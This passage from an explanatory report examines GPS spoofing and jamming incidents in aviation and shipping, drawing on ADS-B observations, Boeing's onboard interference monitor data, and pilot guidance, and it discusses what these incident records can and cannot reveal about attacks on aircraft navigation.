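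Some broadcast positions have been far outside any such circle. *Observations of trends in GPS anomalies affecting aviation* (Garcia, Sirigu and Dolan, 2025) describes a flight from Bangkok to Vienna that lost its GPS position near the Black Sea and then reported false positions in Bulgaria, Hungary and Ukraine. The three work for Aireon, which receives ADS-B signals by satellite and can use their arrival times to estimate an aircraft's position independently of the one it broadcasts. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on March 9, 2025, a Qatar Airways Airbus A350 near Kaliningrad broadcast a track that followed three-quarters of a circle and then went straight north.

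The quality codes in ADS-B broadcasts give only a partial warning of spoofing. PNT Labs' *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation Using ADS-B Data* (2026) warns that the codes can stay normal during spoofing because the receiver treats the false signals as real. It also reports that the codes typically get worse under interference, and Garcia and colleagues usually see poor integrity values when a track jumps. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup's *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* (2024) explains that a typical encounter now begins with jamming, which blocks the real signals and makes the receiver more vulnerable to false ones. These findings are compatible, because quality may drop during the jamming and recover once the receiver accepts the false signals. ADS-B doesn't include the signal-to-noise ratio, so the broadcasts can't show whether the false signals looked unusually strong.

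Physical checks can catch a false position that has normal quality codes. The false tracks that circled Smolensk in Russia implied a speed of about 200 km/h, while an airliner cruises at about 900 km/h. Lo and colleagues think the patterns were aimed at drones or cruise missiles, which would explain why the speed was implausible for an airliner. An attacker targeting the airliner could choose a more believable speed.

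A false ADS-B broadcast shows that a receiver on the aircraft accepted a false signal, but the aircraft's fused position may still have been correct. Garcia and colleagues point out that the ADS-B transmitter typically doesn't use inertial data or ground-based radio aids, even if the aircraft is navigating by them.

Thomas, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI*, describe an onboard monitor that records symptoms of interference and where they occurred. Murphy (2026), in *GNSS RFI*, reports that 886 aircraft made 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025, and 90,532 of those flights had GPS symptoms. Of the affected flights, 19 percent, or about 17,000, had position errors, and 88 percent of the position errors cleared before landing. This category includes cases in which the receiver reported a large vertical uncertainty, so not all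 of the errors were false positions that looked trustworthy.

Murphy warns that spoofing can produce misleading guidance without alerting the crew. Some aircraft systems compare GPS with other sensors, but engineers designed these checks for signal failures, and their effectiveness against spoofing has not been quantified. Other systems do little checking. AIN's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Events Present Growing Danger* (2024) quotes a notice in which the cargo airline UPS told pilots that the ground-proximity warning system could still give false terrain alerts during or after spoofing, even if they switched off GPS updates to the flight computer. Ignoring GPS in one fusion system does not protect another system that receives the same data directly.

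Shen and colleagues cite an earlier investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia since 2016. Like the aviation counts, these figures don't measure how often other instruments corrected the error.

### What incident reports cannot show

None of these incident records includes the attacker's signal power. Boeing's monitor and ADS-B record only the effects, and the power that reaches an aircraft depends on the transmitter, its antenna, the distance and any obstacles. Researchers therefore can't use the incidents to calculate how much more power it took to deceive a fused system than a receiver alone.

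Failed attacks are also mostly missing from the records, because a receiver that ignores a false signal may record nothing unusual. Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a pilot's guide, explains that a partial takeover looks much like jamming, whereas an undetected full takeover can mislead the navigation system for as long as the false signals last. In Boeing's data, 72 percent of affected flights lost GPS. Some of those losses may have come from failed spoofing attempts, but the data can't separate them from ordinary jamming.

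Coverage is uneven too. Lo and colleagues detected no spoofing near the border between India and Pakistan for a short period in April and May 2025, probably because airliners were avoiding the fighting. Changes in detection can also be mistaken for changes in attacks. Aireon's count of false positions rose sharply in November 2024, when the company improved its detection software.

Losing GPS can be dangerous even if the receiver never reports a false position. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) reports that four people died in the crash, which happened in New Mexico in May 2026. Investigators have not yet determined the cause. Experts told Funk that the pilots should have been able to land using ground-based navigation or by sight. A fusion system that correctly rejects a false GPS signal also needs another source good enough to replace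 GPS.
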